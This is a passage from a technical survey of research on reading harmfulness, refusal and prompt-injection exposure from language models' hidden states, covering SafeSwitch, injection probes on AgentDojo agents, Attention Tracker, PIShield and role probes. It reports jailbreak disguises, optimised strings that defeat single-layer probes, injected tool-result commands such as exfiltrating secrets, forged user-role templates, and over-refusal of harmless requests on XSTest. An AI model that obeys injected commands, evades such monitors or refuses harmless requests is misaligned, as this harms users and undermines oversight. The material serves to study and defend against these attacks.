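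Averaged over the four models, the probe's false-positive rate was 2.63% on SORRY-Bench and 21.38% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that models may mistake for harmful ones. The probe missed 6.96% of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench and 7.82% on TrustLLM, another safety benchmark.

### The switchable refusal head

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final hidden state H by a matrix T, called the output head, to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. SafeSwitch adds a second matrix of the same size, the refusal head T_R, and chooses between them:

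P(next token) = softmax(T_R · H) if p(unsafe response) > 0.5

P(next token) = softmax(T · H) otherwise

Han and colleagues made the refusal head by fine-tuning the original one on refusals from GPT-4o, each of which explains why the request is a problem. They left all the other layers unchanged, so the training altered less than 6% of the model's parameters. The switch also wastes little computation, because both heads use the same hidden states. (Other systems use a probe's alarm to make the model reason further instead of refusing.)

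The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better. The other three measure how well it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous (XSTest), responds to open-ended instructions (Alpaca-eval) and answers general knowledge questions (TriviaQA), so higher is better.

| Method | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM | XSTest | Alpaca-eval | TriviaQA |
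|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.11 | 19.19 | 73.50 | 32.58 | 68.10 |
| Prompt urging caution | 49.44 | 10.42 | 63.50 | 29.86 | 67.65 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.33 | 4.48 | 36.50 | 17.17 | 66.90 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.56 | 7.57 | 62.50 | 30.60 | 68.05 |

SafeSwitch cut compliance on SORRY-Bench from 58.11% to 6.56%. Leaving the refusal head always on cut compliance further but halved the XSTest score and nearly halved the Alpaca-eval score, so most of the benefit of the probes comes from keeping the head off when it isn't needed. SafeSwitch also raised the share of refusals that came with an explanation from 33% to 70%.

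SafeSwitch also lowered the XSTest score from 73.5 to 62.5, so a user with an innocent question about killing a mosquito is more likely to get a refusal. The score fell by 20 points on Yi and by 23.5 on Ministral. On Llama, a prompt urging caution lowered the XSTest score about as much as SafeSwitch did, but barely reduced compliance on SORRY-Bench.

Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on requests from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, the same benchmarks that supply the harmful requests in the table. When they trained it on TrustLLM requests alone, Llama still complied with 29.56% of the SORRY-Bench requests. On Qwen, a head trained only on SORRY-Bench reduced compliance on TrustLLM only slightly, from 28.12% to 26.05%. These results support their claim that the system generalises well, but only for some models and benchmarks. The evidence for Llama is better on four further safety benchmarks.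 On one of them, HEx-PHI, the harmfulness score fell from 12.00 to 1.33.

The experiment shows that the probes' predictions are useful, but not that the model itself uses the harmfulness signal to decide whether to refuse. The decision to switch happens outside the model, and an external text classifier could control the refusal head in the same way.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

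A direct way to test whether the two signals are separate is to change one inside the model and observe the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The hidden states at both positions can draw on the whole request.

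Three models refused fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting tokens that normally follow the request. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2, and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2. This suggests that the models encode harmfulness first and form the refusal at the formatting tokens.

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues computed the average hidden state of harmful requests that the model refused, and the average of harmless requests that it accepted. They then took the two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which average they resembled more. The score for a hidden state h is

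s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive score places h with the refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted had positive scores on average, and harmless ones that it refused had negative scores. The hidden states were grouped by harmfulness. At the last formatting token, the pattern reversed and they were grouped by refusal, although in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers.

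Han and colleagues read both of their probes from the last token and suspect that the probes miss information from earlier tokens. The result from Zhao and colleagues may explain some of the false alarms on XSTest. If a harmless request that the model is about to refuse looks like a harmful one at the last token, an instruction probe there may confuse the two. Reading that probe at the end of the request instead might reduce these false alarms.

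Zhao and colleagues also extracted a direction for each concept and steered the models by adding it to their hidden states. Steering in either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request, so they needed a test that would distinguish the two. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No".

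The two directions therefore have different effects on the model, which is stronger evidence that the signals are separate than a probe's accuracy would be. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests likewise had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

### Signals that survive a disguise

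In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues studied how disguising a harmful prompt affects the two signals. They trained a small probe on each layer's last-token state in seven open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful training examples were 1,000 sexually explicit image prompts, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. They then disguised harmful prompts, for example as fiction or role-play.

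Disguises that changed the framing reduced refusals by 41%, but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. Liu and colleagues call this a recognition–enforcement gap, but caution that high probe scores do not imply that a model understands malicious intent or uses these features when it generates an answer. The gap resembles the knowledge-action gap that other researchers report under prompt injection.

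A simpler possible explanation is that a probe trained on explicit descriptions keeps responding to the explicit words, since a fictional frame leaves much of the original prompt in place. The probes' results on other kinds of harm are a reason to take this explanation seriously. On a mixed collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, a detector that combined several layers had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model.

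The same detector correctly classified 91% of the prompts in the Prompt Injection Benchmark. Despite the benchmark's name, Liu and colleagues describe these as jailbreak prompts that ask for illegal or forbidden material, so the figure is not evidence of how well the detector finds instructions hidden in emails or tool results.

Liu and colleagues also measured where the hidden states of prompts disguised by rewording diverge from those of the originals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.7 to 0.8 from the early layers on, then dropped below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. They interpret this as the point where the model overrides its refusal. But the drop may be a consequence of that decision rather than its cause, because the last layers prepare the next word and their states have to differ if the model is about to answer one prompt and refuse the other.

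An attacker who knows the probe can also remove the signal, possibly even if it survives ordinary rewording. Liu and colleagues, with full access to the model and the detector, searched for strings of tokens that would make a harmful prompt look harmless. They succeeded every time against a probe on a single layer, after 13 steps on average. Combining several layers reduced the success rate to at most 58%, which is still high for a security measure.

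### From two directions to two processes

The perpendicular lines that Han and colleagues found are weak evidence for independent processes. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can change the angle between directions. For example, the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are 60 degrees apart, but on a plot that drops the third number they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Even a right angle in the full space would not show that the processes are independent, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

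Even if the harmfulness and refusal directions were truly perpendicular, the model could still compute one signal from the other. The plots also include no harmless requests that the model refused. Zhao and colleagues included this group, which is needed to tell harmfulness and refusal apart.

The two-part probe's four-point advantage could also come from its training labels. The direct probe is trained only on whether an answer was harmful, so it isn't told whether a harmless answer came from a harmless request or a refusal. The two-part probe has separate labels that distinguish these cases, which could help it even if the model used a single process.

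*Detecting What Queries Seek* disputes that the separation is clean. It describes the information in the residual stream as "highly entangled" and recommends deciding when to intervene based on the outputs of the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

The steering experiments provide the best evidence of how the two signals depend on each other. Increasing the harmfulness signal also makes the models refuse, so refusal depends at least partly on harmfulness. But increasing the refusal signal tends to produce refusals without changing the models' answers about whether the request is harmful. These results fit a sequence in which the model first encodes harm and then uses it, along with other information, to produce a refusal. A jailbreak can interfere with the second step and leave the first largely intact.

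## Probing agents at the moment they read an injected tool result

Abdelnabi, Han and their colleagues tested models that receive one request, with at most one document attached, and answer once. An agent instead repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, and everything it has read stays in its prompt. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Latent Signals of Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their study of exposure, tests whether a linear probe can detect when an agent has just read an injection.

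Agents are harder to probe partly because the timing of the attack varies. In AgentDojo, the agent reads a planted injection only if it opens the file or email that contains it, which may happen on the first tool call, on the fifth or never. Every Qwen3-8B run had an injection planted, but the agent read it in only 34,458 of 61,260 runs. When the agent does read it, the prompt may also contain the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and the results of several other tools.

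Some tool results contain instructions the agent is supposed to follow. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and do what it says. The notice announces a rent increase and tells the tenant to adjust the standing order. An attacker may have added a line about changing the account password. A detector that flagged every command in a tool result would block the user's task.

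An injection may also look harmless. One attacker task in the travel application only asks the agent to recommend a particular hotel as gorgeous and worth a visit, but a hotel owner who can plant this request in a review can control the agent's advice. An agent that can take more actions can also do more damage. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify uncontrolled privileges and hidden interactions between systems as security problems that come with a wider range of actions.

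### What counts as exposure

Dong and colleagues read the agent's hidden states each time it is about to respond, and label each reading based only on the latest tool result. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill saved as a file. Below the amount due, a message supposedly from the user tells the agent to first send another account a transaction that includes the name of the user's music streaming service.

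| Reading | What the agent has just read | Injection in the prompt? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | No | Negative |
| 2 | The bill, with the injected message | Yes | Positive |
| 3 | A list of past transactions | Yes | Negative |

The third reading is labeled negative even though the injected message is still in the prompt. The label is the same whether the agent requested the list to check the bill or because it has started on the attacker's task and needs the name of the streaming service. The label would also be negative if the agent had just sent the attacker's transaction and was reading the bank's confirmation.

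So the label records only exposure to an injection, regardless of whether the attack succeeds. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's task in 0.4% of the runs in which it met an injection, and Qwen3-8B in 24.1%, but a positive reading means the same thing for both. The advantage of this label is that a program can assign it by looking for the planted text, without judging what the agent was thinking. According to Dong and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues instead compared the states of hijacked agents with those of agents still on the user's task, which does not separate reading an attack from obeying it.

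Dong and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the exposure label on Qwen3-8B. With the exposure label, the probe's AUROC was between 0.959 and 0.976 on their four test sets. It fell to between 0.874 and 0.932 when they counted every reading after the injection as positive, and to between 0.825 and 0.891 when they labelled readings by whether the attack eventually succeeded. The state before a response therefore carries a clearer sign of what the agent has just read than of what it read some steps earlier. A monitor built on this probe should raise the alarm at once, because later readings may show the attack less clearly. The lower scores for predicting success are unsurprising, since the attack can still succeed or fail when the agent has only just read the injection.

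### Eight models and 92 conditions

The eight models are all open-weight and range from Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, to Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. Their developers released them between April 2025 and July 2026. All ran with reasoning mode on.

Dong and colleagues combined AgentDojo's four applications with six attack templates and four system prompts, two of which warn the agent about instructions in retrieved content. One template does not work in the workspace application, so 92 of the 96 combinations remain. Each template wraps the attacker's task in different words. The plainest only puts "TODO:" before the task, while the longest are formatted messages signed with the user's name.

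They ran every case three times, for about 61,000 runs per model. The median run lasted three or four agent turns, though some lasted 16. They collected between about 201,000 and 334,000 readings from each of seven models. For Kimi-K3, computing costs limited them to the training conditions and the strictest test, with about 54,000 readings.

The training data came from eight conditions, which combine the Slack and workspace applications with two templates and two system prompts. The strict test set has 16 conditions, which combine the other two applications, banking and travel, with the other four templates and the other two system prompts. If a probe had learned only the vocabulary of office email, that would help it little on bank statements.

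However, two of the four "unseen" attacks in the test set share most of their fixed wording with an attack the probe was trained on. The training template is a short preamble followed by the full text of the first test template. The second repeats that text and adds the tool calls that the attacker wants. The other two attacks, a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and a fake system message, are new.

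The claim that the probes work under unseen system prompts also needs checking before anyone relies on it. Kale and Vishwanath reran the released code and found that its configuration file defines only the default prompt. AgentDojo uses the default whenever it does not recognise a prompt's name, so all their runs used the same prompt. The original experiments may not have had this fault, and the original paper prints all four prompts in full.

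### One token, one layer, one probe

Dong and colleagues read the hidden state at the start of the agent's turn, before the agent writes anything. The exact token depends on how each model formats a conversation. Gemma-4-31B is a special case because its format adds no opening marker after a tool result, so the agent continues from the end of the result. The final tokens therefore differ between readings after a tool result and readings after the user's request. Since only readings after a tool result can be positive, a probe on Gemma can label the others negative without detecting anything about injections.

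Before training, they standardise each number in the hidden state:

x′ = (x − m) / s

where m is the average of that number over the training readings and s is its standard deviation. If a number averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 7 becomes 2. This puts all the numbers on the same scale, so that a few large ones do not dominate. They then train a linear probe at each layer for five passes over the data.

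More complicated classifiers did worse. On four layers of Qwen3-8B, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.964 on the strict test, while combining three neighbouring layers lowered it to 0.956. A deeper neural network with shortcut connections averaged 0.897 on single layers. Apparently, a weighted sum is enough to extract the information, and the extra capacity mostly helped the classifier fit details of the training applications. Longer training also hurt on Kimi-K3, where the AUROC fell from 0.974 after one pass over the data to 0.953 after ten.

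### Results on the strict test

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.948 |
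| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.960 |

The signal doesn't grow with the size of the model, and the smallest model has the highest score.

Dong and colleagues chose the best layer for each model by its score on the strict test itself. They acknowledge this, and describe the figures as the strongest signal a probe can read from each model, not as the result of a procedure for choosing layers. The figures are too optimistic as estimates of how well a probe would work in a new application, because a team building a monitor would have to choose the layer before seeing the attacks.

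The comparison of token positions shows that the choice of layer matters more for some models than for others. At four positions near the start of the agent's turn, the average over all layers of Qwen3-8B was 0.936 to 0.950 and the best layer scored 0.973 to 0.980, so almost any layer would work. On Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer scored 0.925 to 0.944, but the average was only 0.718 to 0.843. This weakness doesn't show up in the training scores. At one of those positions, the layers averaged 0.982 on the training data and 0.718 on the strict test. A team that picked its layer by training score could therefore end up with a much weaker detector than the table suggests.

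Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on a small separate set of labelled examples. Kale and Vishwanath did something similar when they trained probes with the same recipe on six models, four of which are in the table. They trained on two applications, tested on the other two, and chose each layer using a fifth of the training data. Under the same labels, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99. High scores evidently do not depend on choosing the layer on the test set. But their test was easier in another respect, since all six attack templates appeared in both training and test data, so it cannot show what the strict figures would have been with a fair choice of layer. (Their main objection is to the evaluation itself, because position and text length can give the label away.)

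### Training on less

The GLM-5.2 probe scored 0.944 on the strict test when trained on only one condition (one application, one attack template and one system prompt), compared with 0.948 when trained on all eight conditions. At least for this model, the variety of the training data made almost no difference to the score.

Dong and colleagues found that independently trained probes point in more similar directions as the training data covers more conditions. Probes trained on narrow data can evidently score well while pointing in different directions. This suggests that several features of the hidden state correlate with exposure to an injection, and that narrow data only partly determines which of them a probe uses.

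The number of readings matters more when it is very small. For Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues repeatedly trained probes on balanced samples of different sizes. With 256 readings, the probe scored 0.909 on the strict test, compared with 0.976 for the best probe trained on all of the roughly 32,000. In small samples, the training score rose quickly while the strict score lagged. The gap narrowed as the sample grew, which they take as evidence that enough data steers a probe away from shortcuts. A few hundred labelled readings could be enough for a company to build a first version of a monitor for its own agent.

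### Other benchmarks, languages and agents

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, with smaller checks on two other agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. The Qwen3-8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.931 on 4,285 readings from InjecAgent with no further training, so it can't have relied entirely on AgentDojo's recurring names, accounts and attack templates.

To test other languages, Dong and colleagues translated AgentDojo's tasks and tool contents into Chinese but kept its structure. They then ran Qwen3-8B on the Chinese version and trained probes on each language.

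| Training data | English test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The loss from switching languages is small, so particular English words can explain only a little of the signal. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried translated injections on Mixtral, the distance also fell only slightly. But the Chinese copy keeps the injections in the same places, so a probe that relied on where injections tend to appear in a run would transfer just as well.

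Part of the loss may be unrelated to language, because the agent did not always take the same steps in Chinese as in English, and 2,797 of 23,654 matched readings had different labels in the two versions. Transfer also depended on the layer. In 31 of 36 layers, a probe trained on Chinese did better on English than one trained on English did on Chinese, with the largest differences around the middle of the network. The scores for the single-language probes are also somewhat optimistic because they come from layer 25, which Dong and colleagues picked for having the best transfer in both directions.

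In another test, Qwen3-8B read transcripts of runs by other agents, and a probe on Qwen's hidden states did about as well as probes trained on those agents' own hidden states. Dong and colleagues suggest that a company whose agent runs on a closed model could have a small open model read along and flag attacks.

The same result weakens the idea that the probe detects something private about the agent under attack. If a different model can compute the signal from the transcript, the signal mainly reflects the text and how language models in general represent it, not necessarily how the agent itself reacted. In the WildChat experiment, by contrast, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the reading changed with the model's instructions even though the same kind of external text remained in place.

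### Where and when the signal is strongest

The best layer to probe ranges from the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3. It falls in the first third of the network in the three Qwen3.5 models, in the middle in GLM-5.2, and in the later layers in Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B, Gemma-4-31B and Kimi-K3. This suggests that the location depends more on model family than on size.

The Qwen3.5-9B probe peaks at layer 2, so it may be responding to something much simpler than the Qwen3-8B probe at layer 34, even though both have the same task and labels. By layer 2, the model has had little chance to work out whether a request conflicts with what the user wants, and attention may have gathered only traces of typical words and formatting from the tool result. In TaskTracker's control with naturally phrased questions, the early layers could barely distinguish a command from a remark with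 the same content.

The signal is clearest just before the agent responds and fades as it writes. On Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC on the strict test was 0.973 to 0.980 at the four positions around the start of the agent's turn, 0.935 after the agent had finished its reasoning, and 0.794 after it had written the tool call. On Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding figures were 0.925 to 0.944, 0.837, and 0.712. Han and colleagues saw a similar decline when they applied their probe for harmful requests to the state after the first words of the answer.

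This is convenient for a defender, who wants the warning before the agent calls a tool. But probes that Dong and colleagues trained at one token position in Qwen3.5-9B often did worse at a neighbouring one, so a defender might have to retrain the probe after even a small change in the conversation format.

### Base models

Dong and colleagues tested the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B to see whether the signal is already present before the training that turns a model into an assistant. A base model has only been pre-trained to predict the next token of a large body of text. Because base models have not learned the special markers of the chat format, the researchers wrote out the agents' conversations as plain text, with each speaker's role as an ordinary word, and ended the text where the assistant's next message would begin. They then trained new probes on the usual eight conditions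 and tested them on the strict set.

The best probes reached 0.964 on Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.945 on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, both at layer 20. The assistant versions had scored 0.976 and 0.934. Later training therefore did little to change how well a linear probe can read exposure, although the best layer moved from 20 to 34 in one model and from 20 to 2 in the other. (The formats differ, so the small gaps in score mean little.)

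Pre-training would plausibly produce such a signal, because predicting what an assistant will write next requires taking account of any new request that has just appeared, whoever made it. After processing the landlord's notice, a base model can predict that the next message will deal with the standing order, the password or both. It can do this without a concept of an attack or any training against attacks.

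The result does not show that base models represent injections as threats. Their pre-training text may include chat transcripts and articles about prompt injection, so they may already have learned about the subject. The probes also learned from labelled attacks, and any pattern in the conversations that separates the labels would be available in a base model too. Running the same test on an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the score comes from the text alone and how much from what the model learned. Dong and colleagues also conclude that later training fails to connect the signal fully to safe action, but the base-model scores are evidence only about where the signal comes from.

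## Attention, gradients and perceived speaker as signs of an injection

A high score from an exposure probe doesn't show what the injection does to the model. Other researchers started with a hypothesis about how injections work and looked for a matching signal. For example, an injection might draw the model's attention away from the user's request, or the model might represent the attacker's sentence as something the user wrote.

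### Attention to the user's instruction

Attention, the component that moves information between tokens, consists of many heads in each layer. For every token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, add up the weight that a head gives to the user's instruction from the last token of the prompt:

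A(l, h) = sum of the weights from the last token to the instruction's tokens, for head h in layer l

In the email example, a head might give 0.6 of its weight to the request for a summary when the supplier's message is clean, and only 0.2 when the message contains an injection. Hung and colleagues call this drop the distraction effect. The weights add up to 1, so any weight that moves to the injected line must come from other parts of the prompt. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last token, so a drop in that token's attention to the request suggests that the injection has displaced the request as the main influence on the answer. This isn't certain, because the request can still reach the last token through other heads or intermediate tokens.

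Most heads don't show the effect clearly, so Hung and colleagues select the ones that do. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences, which they paired with an instruction to say a random word. For the attack version, they added a command to ignore that instruction and say something else. They keep a head if

(μ_clean − 4σ_clean) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ is the average of A over the clean or attacked examples and σ is its standard deviation. For example, if a head has averages of 0.60 and 0.20 with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, the result is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12, and the head stays. With standard deviations of 0.06, the result is 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08, and the head drops out.

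On Llama-3 8B, this rule keeps about 0.3% of the heads (roughly three of 1,024). The focus score is the average of A over the selected heads, and a score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm. On a public set of short prompts from the company deepset, the selected heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together.

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the deepset prompts, and 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of short text tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection. Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.75 and 0.97 on the same two sets. Attention Tracker needs no collection of real attacks, and it uses attention weights that the model already computes.

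Attack styles with higher success rates left less total attention on the instruction. This supports the idea that attacks divert attention from it. But the comparison is between styles, so it doesn't show that the score can predict which individual attacks will succeed. It also doesn't show that the loss of attention causes the success.

### Long documents and tool results

The share of attention that one part of a prompt receives depends on how much other text the prompt contains. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly on Llama-3. But when Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Attention Tracker on clean passages from two long-document benchmarks in *PIShield*, it flagged 99% of the passages from one and 98% from the other. On four sets of shorter texts, it raised no false alarms but missed between 53% and 100% of the attacks. In *RAP-ID*, Yang, Peng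 and colleagues (2026) found that Attention Tracker on Qwen3-8B caught 99.98% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect injection, but also flagged 62% of the harmless prompts from Alpaca.

These results are compatible with the high AUROCs if the typical score differs between datasets, so that no single threshold works for all of them.

Agents raise a different difficulty, because there even the ranking fails. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo at the step where the agent processes the injected tool result. With the original head selection, the average AUROC over five models was 0.57, ranging from 0.39 on Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting the heads on AgentDojo data raised the average only to 0.62. (Their score is the instruction's share of the attention to instruction and data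 combined, as in the public code for Attention Tracker. The original paper's formula uses the attention to the instruction alone.)

Attention Tracker failed partly because its selection rule discards every head that gives the user's instruction a larger share of attention when the tool result contains an injection. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of the heads did this. Some heads may attend back to the user's request in response to a competing one, but the experiment doesn't test this.

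Kawasaki and Lee replaced the simple average with a linear classifier that weights every head and uses both increases and decreases in attention. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. Attention patterns in agents therefore seem to contain a sign of the injection, but not the simple, general one that Hung and colleagues described. The evidence is thin because memory limits restricted the test to 51 AgentDojo samples from the banking and Slack applications.

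Yang and colleagues attribute the false alarms on harmless prompts to a method that treats any strong shift of attention as an attack. Their detector multiplies the attention shift by a measure of how closely each token's internal representation resembles those of 50 system prompts, then adds a term for words associated with risk. On Qwen3-8B, it flagged 1.35% of the Alpaca prompts and caught 98.6% of the BIPIA attacks. However, it caught only 26% of the attacks in the agent benchmark InjecAgent, compared with 81% for Attention Tracker.

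### Gradients and a one-layer detector

InstructDetector, the detector that Wen and colleagues compared with TaskTracker, uses gradients as well as hidden states. A gradient measures how a small change to each of the model's weights would change a loss. Here the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the reply "Sure" after the external text. "Sure" is a natural reply to an instruction but not to an encyclopedia article, so the two kinds of text should produce different gradients. Wen and colleagues feed the last token's hidden state and the gradients of the attention layers into a small neural network, which they trained on only 200 texts.

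With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector classified 99.60% of texts correctly when they came from the same sources as the training texts, and 96.90% when both the articles and the instructions were of a new kind. The gradients added little to this accuracy. Hidden states alone scored 99.30% and 96.20% in the two tests, and gradients alone scored 99.00% and 96.25%. Discarding the texts the detector flagged cut the attack success rate on BIPIA from 33.57% to 0.12% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

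When asked directly whether a text contained a hidden instruction, a language model answered correctly in 45% to 57% of cases, which is about chance. A model's answers may therefore not reflect a signal that is easy to read from its hidden states.

PIShield is simpler still. Zou and colleagues train a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at a single layer, choosing the layer by its accuracy on a fifth of their 20,000 training examples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average across six datasets, including the two with long documents, and missed 1.4% of injections across eight.

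Neither detector receives the user's request, so neither can detect a conflict between that request and the injection. Zou and colleagues say that PIShield detects whether external data contains an instruction, and they expect false alarms when that data contains a legitimate instruction. The landlord's notice in AgentDojo would be one example.

Zou and colleagues found no layer that gave good results in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions. They conclude that instruction tuning plays a critical role. But Dong and colleagues could read exposure about as well from two Qwen base models as from the assistant versions. The studies differ in models, data and prompt format, and Zou and colleagues measured errors at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC, so it is too early to say that the signal depends on instruction tuning.

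Zou and colleagues also optimised injections to evade PIShield and control the model at the same time, with full access to both. The probe still missed at most 2% of them. In contrast, Liu and colleagues had defeated a single-layer probe every time in their work on disguised harmful prompts. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict, because wording that makes the model obey also makes the instruction easier to detect. Their 100-step search may instead have been too weak.

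### Role probes

All of these detectors look for an instruction or its effects. Ye and colleagues instead measure which speaker a model attributes a passage to. They distinguish five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and a tool's output.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a role probe. Text in user tags usually sounds like a user's questions and requests, and text in reasoning tags sounds like analysis. A probe trained on such conversations could predict the role from the wording alone, even if the tags had no effect on the model. It would be useless for studying injections, where the wording doesn't match the tag.

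Ye and colleagues avoid this by holding the text constant. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage into each of the five sets of tags, so the same passage appears once as a user's message, once as a tool's output, and so on. Only the tags' effect on the hidden states can then distinguish the five versions. The researchers leave out the hidden states of the tags themselves and add random filler text so that a passage's position doesn't reveal its role.

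The probe is a linear classifier with five outputs. For each role r it computes a score z_r = w_r·h + b_r from a token's hidden state h, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r | h) = e^(z_r) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all five roles k)

If a token scores 2 for the user, 1 for a tool and 0 for each of the other three roles, the probability is about 0.56 for the user and 0.21 for a tool. Ye and colleagues call the user probability the token's Userness and the tool probability its Toolness. CoTness is the probability for the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought. They score a passage by averaging the relevant probability over its tokens, normally at a middle layer.

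The probes weren't trained on conversations, but they still worked on a chat about growing tomatoes. The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. The CoTness of the reasoning was still 83% when Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, and 85% when they wrapped the entire chat in user tags. With the user tags, the reasoning's Userness was only 2%.

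They repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. In their correct tags, users' messages had an average Userness of 84% to nearly 100%, depending on the model. In tool tags, where Userness should ideally be close to zero, it was still 76% to 88%, and Toolness was at most 20%. An agent that finds a command in a web page faces the same mismatch, because the tag marks the text as a tool's output but the wording sounds like a user.

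The probes could not have learned in training what users sound like, so their response to wording indicates that the tags and the wording affect some of the same features of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues call the result role confusion, and conclude that the model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment shows only that style dominates these probes' readings when style and tag conflict, which is the case that matters for security. The training passages were neutral in style, so the probes were not trained to distinguish a tag from a misleading style. The model might also store the true tag along another direction that the probes did not learn to use. Training new probes on text in which style and tag vary independently would show whether the source is still readable. If it is,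 the model keeps the information but may fail to use it.

### Userness and the success of attacks on agents

To test whether the probe readings were connected to behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates. Some templates stated that the text came from the user, a tool or another source. Others imitated message headers from the chat formats of other models, and some gave no role at all.

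They measured the Userness of the command's tokens, excluding those of the template and the web page. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Claiming to be the user was evidently enough to move the representation of identical words towards that of user text.

Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 attacks and grouped them by Userness. The attack success rate rose almost steadily, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. They measured Userness before the model had written any of its response.

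Templates that claim to be the user might succeed for some other reason and have high Userness only as a side effect, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from Userness and the template's declared role. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. For a given declared role, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Even small formatting differences that changed Userness were associated with changes in success.

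The regression makes a coincidence unlikely, but it does not show that Userness causes obedience. Two templates that declare the same role can still differ in how clearly they separate the command from the page, which could affect both the command's Userness and its chance of success. The result also comes from only one model and one kind of theft.

A smaller test suggests that role readings matter beyond injections. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the two roles' readings predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* provides a partial independent check on injections. In an exploratory test, it adapted role probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model to measure resemblance to the system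 role, and reported AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82.

### Forged reasoning and the removal of style

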